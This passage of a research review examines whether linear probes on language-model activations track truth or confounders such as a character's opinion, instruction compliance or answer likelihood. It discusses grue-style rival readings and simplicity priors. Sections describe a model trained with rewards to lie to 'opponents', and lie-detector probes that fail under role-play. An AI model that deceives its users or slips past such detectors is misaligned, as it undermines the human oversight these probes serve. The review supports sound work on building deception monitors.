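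The second theorem extends the tie from idealised probes to real ones, whose loss is never exactly zero. It turns any actual probe into a probe for any property we like, without changing the loss. Where the probe's answer to a question doesn't match the property, we replace each of its two numbers *p* by 1 − *p*, and we leave the other answers alone. For the cats question, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from 1, so the consistency loss is still 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss, which takes the smallest of the two numbers and their complements. This is 0.1 both before and after the change.

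The second theorem uses exclusive-or to construct a rival probe. This probe gives the original probe's answers on some questions and the reversed answers on the rest, much like the day-night rival.

Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe can be linear. Requiring linearity excludes little when activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few hundred questions. The starting weights, the optimiser and the wording of the prompts, among other things, affect which of the remaining probes training finds, and nobody has a good argument that these favour truth.

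### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which probes training finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when the words were added. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained on labelled reviews still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

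The extra word had an effect even though both texts in a pair end with it and it should therefore cancel out when we compare them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the effect through exclusive-ors. Let *y* be +1 for the text that calls the review positive and −1 for the text that calls it negative, and let *w* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Both texts have the same *w*, so the difference in *w* is zero. But if the model also stores the product *w*·*y*, which represents the exclusive-or, the difference in that product is *w* − (−*w*) = 2*w*, which reveals the word.

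Truth satisfies the consistency requirement in the same way. Let *s* be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A text that gives the review the label *y* is true when *s*·*y* is +1, and *s*·*y* differs by 2*s* between the two texts. Because "this text is true" and "this text says positive and Banana, or negative and Shed" are each the product of the label and something else in the prompt, the consistency requirement can't distinguish them.

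A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and then included at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the review. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where it became clear only after the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

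Even the "Alice's opinion" reading has a rival, because the prompts ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and the direction might only track whether the last word matches the one Alice used. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results fit both readings equally well. Prompts in which Alice expresses the same opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved this film", would help to distinguish them.

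In a third experiment, Alice, who dislikes capitalism, sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies. Nothing in the prompt stated her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and correct answers for everything else, while the other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate. Those probes followed the rule Alice would use, even though "the right topic, except for companies" sounds as artificial as the day-night rival.

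### Why prominent features win

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tests each term of the loss separately. On five datasets, full contrast-consistent probes were 87 to 100 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 81 to 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, but 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which was meant to single out truth, therefore contributes much less than the confidence loss, which was added to prevent a trivial solution.

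The confidence loss favours directions of high variance, because a probe can only give numbers near 0 or 1 if activations lie far apart along its direction. Truth is often one of these directions, because the two texts in a pair are supposed to differ in little else. If the prompts contain something more prominent, the loss favours that over truth. Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions where the inconsistency is small *relative* to the variance, which would at least stop the search from favouring directions just for their high variance.

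More recent methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of label-free methods, along with methods trained on labelled easy questions and then applied to hard ones. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

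They also used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When they prompted for correctness, nearly every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. Combining several probes helped in some cases, but no technique worked reliably. In smaller tests, the remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which normalises groups of similar activations separately, did not change their overall conclusion.

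### When two labels agree on every example

Labelling reviews by sentiment helps rule out a rival reading of the probe only if the sample includes reviews whose labels would differ under that reading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the two sets of labels don't differ.

A prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or an opponent (Jayabahu's word is "rival") and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and an opponent the opposite:

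| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent | 1 | 0 |
| Opponent | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we train a probe on conversations with allies, where the model is truthful. In every example, the secret bit matches the prescribed answer. A researcher who wanted a probe for the truth and one who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same labels and training procedure, so they would get the same weights. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Adding more conversations with allies can't distinguish the two readings.

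With opponents, the two readings make opposite predictions, because a secret bit of 1 means a prescribed answer of 0 and vice versa. Every pair of cases that AUROC counts as a success for one label is therefore a failure for the other, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1 for any model. If the probe scores 0.2 as a truth detector, it scores 0.8 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, with rewards until it lied to opponents every time. A truth probe fitted on allies alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on opponents at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. Probes fitted on allies and opponents together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded whether a statement was true. Someone who saw only the first score and trusted the name "truth probe" might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped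 representing it.

This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed probes had 700 training examples, the others had only about 350, and no comparison used equal numbers. The mixed probes also needed labelled examples of lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught lying yet.

Because the prompt stated the bit, the mixed probes may also have detected a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models in that version lied reliably, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the dramatic case.

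A probe fitted on allies doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two models gave opponents the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes for those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. A detector of the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, and a detector of the model's actual answer should have scored near chance, so truth is the best of the three readings for these models. In the models that lied consistently, the probes still scored 1.000 in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

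### Refitted and frozen probes

Comparing prompts also requires choosing whether to train a new probe for each prompt or keep the old one. Jayabahu tried both with fourteen variants of the instruction to deceive opponents, using Llama-3.1-8B with unchanged weights.

A single probe, fitted once on a reference prompt and then frozen, separated truth from lies in conversations with opponents with an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen variants. When each variant got its own probe, fitted on its conversations with allies, the range widened to 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if the wording of the instruction could reverse how the model represented truth. The largest gap came from a variant where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly.

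These are two different directions in the same model, and the usual test can't distinguish them because the held-out set, like the training data, contains only allies. Freezing a probe isn't a general solution either. When Jayabahu took directions fitted on the version with a stated bit and applied them to the version where the model had to infer the bit, scores fell as low as 0.282, while probes newly fitted on the second version reached 1.000.

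### Lie detectors and role-play

Jayabahu's game has only one obvious rival to truth, but real training data for lie detectors can have several at once. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines eight earlier approaches, one of them in two versions, on three models. It tests whether these probes still flag a falsehood when the model is playing a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of thirteen other characters who reject basic facts.

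They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They kept only questions where this default answer was also factually correct. This makes the labels clean, but it also means that every answer in the dataset that agrees with the facts also agrees with the model's default answer, and vice versa, so we can't tell from any score on it which of the two a probe detects.

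In the first version of the test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a prompt that set up a character. A probe could therefore get every label right by detecting which prompt preceded the answer. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt, which they call *shared-persona prefill*. For example, a true answer about the Moon landing now follows an instruction to be a conspiracy theorist.

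They also built three tests in which truth goes against a suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to answer wrongly.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

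The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Be honest" or "be dishonest", with labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
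| "Be honest" or "be untruthful", without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
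| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the compliance column, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and most scored below 0.2, so they usually ranked a wrong answer in the required brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The exception scored 0.956, but it scored only 0.000 on persona belief and 0.196 in the first column, so its high compliance score does not make it a better truth detector.

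An answer in the wrong brackets is presumably also an unlikely one, so likelihood may contribute to the compliance results, but for some probes it can't fully explain them. The "Did you lie?" probe and the chat version of the facts probe both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test, where the true answer was much less likely than the false one, and still failed on compliance.

The new training mix consists of simple facts, negated facts and what von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, and "Yes" counts as honest. So the honest answer now violates the instruction and is very unlikely. Because the mix is designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance, the perfect scores for these two confounders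 in the last row aren't surprising.

The shared-persona result is better evidence because the probe had never seen such characters. The score fell only slightly, from 0.980 to 0.976. Removing the forced-opposite questions, and the chemistry topic that came with them, lowered the shared-persona score to 0.885 and the compliance score to 0.105. The chemistry topic by itself made almost no difference.

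The probe still did worse on characters from fictional worlds than on most others. It scored 0.892 for the British wizard from the Harry Potter books on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3, possibly because the training texts describe these worlds in such detail that facts about them get mixed up with facts about ours.

### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

The "Did you lie?" probe had its best results on Gemma 4, scoring 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.171 under shared-persona prefill. Without the shared-persona result, there would have been good reason to call it a lie detector.

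Something besides the three tested confounders must therefore be affecting this probe, and nobody knows what it is. Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it doesn't seem to explain the problem alone. In a control experiment on Llama, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, and the same kind of probe scored 0.991. They expect that many more confounders remain to be found, and that one might make their own probe fail.

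The same training data can also produce directions that represent different things in different models. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. So even a careful study of the direction a training set produces in one model is only weak evidence about the direction it will produce in another.

### Other layers and other tasks

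A direction's content can also change between layers of the same network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B is explained by each of the two directions from *Truth is Universal*, the general truth direction and the product direction. At layer 7, the product direction explained about 38 per cent and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. The general direction explained the larger share in the middle layers. Whether a researcher concludes that a probe detects truth or the product may therefore depend on which layer they examined.

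How well a probe generalizes also depends on the kind of statement. At layer 25, probes trained on simple statements about cities also worked well on pairs of such statements joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained to check such counts for two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. With two cities, the model can compare two separate facts without counting. Probes for arithmetic with two operations likewise scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

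Unlike the reversals in the compliance test, a score of 0.57 is close to chance, so the direction is only weakly related to the truth of the longer statements. Such failures still matter for the content hypothesis, because a sample of simple facts fits "true" and "true, as far as one can tell by recalling a fact" equally well, and the second reading doesn't predict that the direction will track truth when a statement requires counting.

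Even asking for a judgement changed the direction that separated true from false. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. The tests covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the difference between tasks.

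### A horse probe trained without horses

Confounders are at least as common in pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect horses in the activations of an image classifier, using 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free pictures that this probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to separate them from other horse-free pictures.

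They repeated this for 148 concepts and tested both kinds of probe on detecting real instances of each concept. The ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average, and the probes trained on mistakes were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

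Some of this overlap is built into the procedure. The pictures were selected using the first probe, so the second was bound to learn some of what the first responds to. The mistakes may also include things that look like horses, and a detector of horse-like animals is less of a problem than a detector of grass. But the experiment shows that a probe can score well above chance on a concept without a single example of it, and the visualisations suggest that scenery plays a large part. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation. The one for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky tends to appear there.

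### Natural confounders and gerrymandered rivals

Goodman's riddle matters for truth probes even though grue is contrived, because the rival readings are mostly ordinary properties, such as what Alice thinks, what the task requires and whether an answer follows instructions. People had words for these *natural confounders* long before anyone trained a probe, so a ban on odd predicates doesn't exclude them. It excludes only *gerrymandered* rivals, whose exceptions somebody has stipulated, such as "true, except in texts of exactly 412 words, where it's false".

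A natural confounder can also look gerrymandered if we describe it in the wrong words. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer is "the true answer when talking to an ally and the false answer when talking to an opponent", which sounds just like grue. But the true answer can equally well be defined in terms of the prescribed answer, just as "green" can be defined in terms of "grue". The prescribed answer is a serious candidate because a model has to work it out to play the game well, whereas nobody has suggested why a model would need to reverse the truth in texts of 412 words.

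A practical advantage of natural confounders is that we can think of them in advance and test for them. On a single forced-opposite question, the true answer is neither the compliant answer nor the likely one. If the probe scores the true answer higher, neither compliance nor likelihood explains the result. But we still can't tell whether the probe detects truth or the model's default answer, because these agree on this question. If the probe scores the true answer lower, we can't tell whether compliance or likelihood is responsible, because those two also agree.

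The listed confounders are a familiar problem that researchers can address with better datasets. Goodman's argument matters for the rivals that aren't on the list. Suppose that before any tests we give "truth" a probability of 40 per cent, three listed confounders 50 per cent together, and the unlisted rivals that agree with truth on all our tests the remaining 10 per cent. If the probe then passes every test and we can rule out the three confounders, the probability of truth rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. But the probability of the unlisted rivals also doubles, from 10 to 20 per cent, because the tests leave the odds between truth and those rivals at four to one.

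## Simplicity as a reason to prefer one reading

If two readings of a direction pass all the same tests, most people will choose the simpler one, and "red" looks simpler than "red in a daylight scene, green in a night scene". But people call three things simple here. A predicate is simple if it has a short definition in some language. A probe is simple if it does little computation of its own, for example because its weights are small. An explanation of the whole network is simple if it accounts for the network's behaviour with few assumptions.

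Preferring short predicates and preferring small probe weights can favour different readings. In a network that stores the day-night rival more strongly than colour, the probe with the smallest weights follows the rival, although "red" is still the shorter word. An argument for short predicates therefore doesn't by itself justify preferring small weights.

### The length of a predicate

We can measure the length of a predicate in bits. In a given language, K is the length of a hypothesis's shortest description. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, K is the hypothesis's *Kolmogorov complexity*. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) turns these lengths into prior probabilities by giving each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the prior.

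Suppose "red" takes 10 bits in our language and the day-night rival takes 40. The prior odds are then 2^30 to 1, about a billion to one, in favour of "red". A grue-speaker has a basic colour word for the day-night rival. Because we can define either word from the other in the same way, the two lengths swap, and the grue-speaker's odds are a billion to one in favour of the rival. Day pictures fit both hypotheses, so they don't change either speaker's odds.

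The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant *C* such that

> |K_P(*x*) − K_Q(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every *x*.

The proof puts an interpreter for Q, written in P, in front of the shortest Q program for *x*. This gives a P program for *x* that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with P and Q swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as examples, and adds that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

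The choice of language does matter for short descriptions. Changing the language can lengthen one description by *C* and shorten another by *C*, so the theorem guarantees that two hypotheses keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2*C*. In the example, "red" and its rival differ by 30 bits. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. A difference of that size is small for a long file, but even 100 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about 10^30.

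### Can more data or a better language help?

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) grants that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, but calls grue a "small-n effect", which becomes less important as learning problems grow. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) sets out a result that makes this precise for a predictor that averages over many hypotheses. The loss of a prediction is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most −log₂ *w* bits, however long the sequence.

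Our grue-speaker gives "red" a weight of 2^(−40), so starting with the wrong words adds at most 40 bits of loss. But if "red" and the rival were the only hypotheses, about 30 of those bits would come from the first night picture. The grue-speaker would confidently predict the wrong score, see the right one and recover. Someone who relies on a probe at night without checking the answers never gets that correction, and more day pictures can't provide it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence we can always choose a language that predicts any continuation we like.

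The guarantee also holds for any positive weights, so it gives no special support to weights based on simplicity. The full method isn't computable, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. So if we use approximations to answer the worry about computability, we can't also use the long-run guarantee to answer the worry about language.

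Another reply is to use only natural languages, for which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* expects a constant of reasonable size. We might count a language as natural if it has a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the choice to the reference language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data, which makes the string long and the choice of language less important. That seems sensible, but the choice between readings then depends mostly on what we know about cameras, lighting and colour, and only a little on brevity.

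There is one mathematical argument for short hypotheses that doesn't depend much on vocabulary. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* presents it as the closest thing to a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Before looking at the labels, fix a class of *H* hypotheses. If we then draw

> *m* = (1/ε) · ln(*H*/δ)

labelled examples at random, the chance is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class that fits them all is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the collection. With 20-bit descriptions there are about a million hypotheses, and for ε = δ = 0.01 we need about 1,850 examples. Longer descriptions allow more hypotheses, and so require more examples.

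The theorem explains why short hypotheses are safer, but like a held-out test, it covers only new cases from the same source. The paper describes this restriction as the theorem's most serious drawback.

### Tying simplicity to measurement

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Luigi Scorzato tries to remove simplicity's dependence on language. The paper begins with an extreme version of the grue trick. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by introducing a new symbol Ξ that stands for all its equations at once, so if any language is allowed, every theory is equally short.

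Scorzato therefore restricts which reformulations count. A theory must specify which quantities count as directly measurable, and a single direct measurement must give a value with a *convex* error range, which in one dimension means a range without gaps. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees, but one reading can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and also predict the same measurements with the same precision. A theory's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in any language.

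Suppose we photograph a red car at dusk. We measure its colour as red, with a small error, and the light as near the boundary between day and night. In our vocabulary, the possible values form one connected region. In the grue-speaker's vocabulary, the car has either one basic colour or the opposite one, with nothing in between, so the region splits in two. The grue-speaker can report a wider range that covers the gap, which makes the theory less accurate, or introduce a new directly measurable quantity, which makes it longer. The theory that uses "red" is therefore preferable whichever vocabulary we start with.

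Scorzato argues that we can define words as we like but can't choose so freely what we measure. This answers the objection that someone might build an instrument that measures the day-night colour directly. The answer seems right for emeralds, because nobody has such an instrument and nothing in known physics suggests that one is possible.

The reply is weaker for a neural network, because a network is itself a kind of instrument, and training can give it a direction that carries −*c*·*l*. Reading that direction gives a single number as directly as reading any other. Scorzato could rightly answer that such a direction adds a term to our theory of the network, but the theory needs that term if the network has the direction.

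The argument also requires an uncertain boundary, such as dusk, that splits the error range. There is no such boundary when we compare truth with the product of truth and negation, because we can easily see whether a sentence contains "not". Nor does the argument help us choose between truth and most of the natural confounders that have caused truth probes to fail. "True" and "what Alice thinks" are both short and easy to check, and Scorzato's rule is to keep both theories when their complexity differs by less than we can reliably estimate.

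Scorzato offers the rule only as a description of which theories scientists accept. That is a fair answer to Goodman's question, but someone who wants to use a probe at night needs to know how it will behave then.

### A low prior without simplicity

An earlier version of Scorzato's paper argues that the same trick works against Bayesians, because they need some non-empirical criterion for choosing priors. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to supply such a criterion that does not depend on the length of a predicate.

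Suppose we will observe *n* emeralds in a random order that doesn't depend on their color. Then all orderings of a given number of green and blue emeralds are equally probable. "All emeralds are grue" requires the first *k* emeralds to be green and the rest blue. This is only one of the "*n* choose *k*" possible orderings of *k* green emeralds and *n* − *k* blue ones, so its prior probability is at most 1 divided by that number. With *k* = 5, the limit is 1/252 for ten emeralds and 1/15,504 for twenty. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because all-green emeralds have only one ordering.

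A grue-speaker might assume instead that all orderings of grue and bleen emeralds are equally probable, which would put the same limit on "all green". Neth replies that random sampling doesn't imply this. For example, suppose two emeralds are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green with probability 0.4, and "grue" means green if observed first and blue if observed second. Two green emeralds are then grue followed by bleen, and two blue ones are bleen followed by grue. These orderings have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, even though we draw the emeralds at random. A grue-speaker who insists that they are equal therefore has a different belief about the world as well as a different vocabulary.

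Neth admits that the axioms of probability don't rule out that belief, and doesn't claim to explain why we treat some properties but not others as independent of observation. For probes, though, the more serious difficulty is random sampling. Here pictures take the place of emeralds, and "the direction's score matches the colour" takes the place of "green". If we choose at random which pictures to check, we get a low prior for the rival hypothesis that the score matches in all the pictures we check and in no others. This deals well with rivals like the one about marble 100.

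It doesn't deal with the day-night rival when every checked picture is a day picture. Those pictures aren't a random sample of all pictures, and whether the score matches may well depend on the light. Neth allows for the same problem with emeralds. If green ones lie nearer the surface, the early finds may be weak evidence about the later ones.

### Simple probes and random labels

Probing researchers have mostly worried about the simplicity of the probe, since a flexible one can memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained probes on these random tags as well as on the real ones. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. The results for the first layer of ELMo, a language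 model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random parts of it during training, but this didn't reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and a well-chosen penalty on large weights did.

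In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) wanted a measure that didn't require hand-tuning the probe. They drew on the minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises as the idea that the shortest description of data provides the best explanation of it. In their setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender uses a probe to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits to send, and one to which it gives 0.5 takes one bit.

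The receiver also needs the probe, and Voita and Titov accounted for it in two ways. Their variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, which are fewer when the weights don't need to be precise. Their online code sends the labels in portions and retrains the probe after each one, so a pattern the probe can learn from a few examples shortens the code for all later portions. At ELMo's bottom layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. But with the variational code, the real tags took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267. The online code gave a similar result.

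Neither method can distinguish "red" from the day-night rival. The two predicates give identical labels on day pictures, so their selectivity and code length are also identical. Strictly, high selectivity indicates only that a representation encodes something that matches the labels, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

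These methods have critics even as tests of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 per cent on random tags with a method that had done little learning of its own in the paper's other tests. It concluded that activations may contain the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a more basic objection, that there is no reason to want a simple probe if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations carry about a label, since a more flexible probe can give a better estimate.

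### Controls that test a particular rival

Random-label controls are still common. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification were 69 to 91 per cent accurate on thirteen models, and shuffling the labels reduced their accuracy to about 33 per cent, which is chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports similar controls, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still explains and uses description-length probing. Such control results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the probes' accuracy.

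Some recent controls test a specific rival reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

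*Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model's training data included a benchmark's questions. It requires comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise compares its probes with classifiers that use only the text, and it leaves whole types of scenario out of the probes' training data.

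These controls provide evidence about what a direction detects, because each one tests whether a specific rival interpretation could explain the scores by itself. That evidence has little to do with how simple the probe is.

### What a weight penalty prefers

We can work out what the usual penalty on large weights does in the colour-and-light example. Let the network store colour at scale *s* along one direction and the product *c*·*l* at scale 1 along another, at right angles to the first. A picture's activation is then (*s*·*c*, *c*·*l*). By day *l* is −1, so the activation is (*s*·*c*, −*c*), and a probe with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) fits the sample perfectly if

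> *s*·*w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is *w*₁ = *s*/(*s*² + 1) and *w*₂ = −1/(*s*² + 1). At night the activation is (*s*·*c*, *c*), and this probe's score is

> *c*·(*s*² − 1)/(*s*² + 1).

The table compares this probe with one that reads only colour and one that reads only the day-night rival. All three give exactly *c* by day.

| Scale of colour, *s* | Squared weights, colour only | Squared weights, rival only | Squared weights, smallest | Night score of the smallest |
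|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6*c* |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6*c* |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8*c* |

The day and night scores are in the same proportions as when we subtracted average activations, because the day pictures all lie on one line and both methods give a direction along it. So the penalty favours "red" only if the network already stores red more strongly than the product. Even then it never produces the pure colour probe, because using a little of the product always reduces the weight needed. A stronger penalty shrinks the scores but doesn't change the direction.

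The result also depends on units. Researchers often rescale each number in the activation to have the same spread before they train a probe. If colour and the product occupy one number each, this sets *s* to 1, and a probe that would have read 0.8*c* at night now reads zero. Simplicity depends on scale here much as the simplicity of a predicate depends on vocabulary. But the original scale is a fact about the network, so we can at least learn something about how the network stores things from a probe that uses it.

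### Weight penalties and the directions a network uses

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied whether a penalty leads probes to directions that the network actually uses. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared prediction error, with *ridge regression*, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

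> *w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target in the sample, σ² is its variance and *n* is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the formula divides by the variance alone.

This is a problem for quiet components, along which activations hardly vary. A component unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ·σ_f/√*n*, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ·√*n*), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an unrelated component typically gets a weight of about 0.01 if σ is 1, but about 1.1 if σ is 0.01. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to the divisor and reduces the weight of 1.1 to about 0.0001.

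Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and the correct output for any such probabilities can be calculated exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B, given prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". In Llama, they replaced one person's value along the probe direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

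They also trained a direction on the results of such interventions, as a reference. In the table, the reading error is the mean squared error of the probe's predictions, and the intervention error measures how far the network's output after an intervention is from the correct output.

| Network | Direction | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
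| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | Reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
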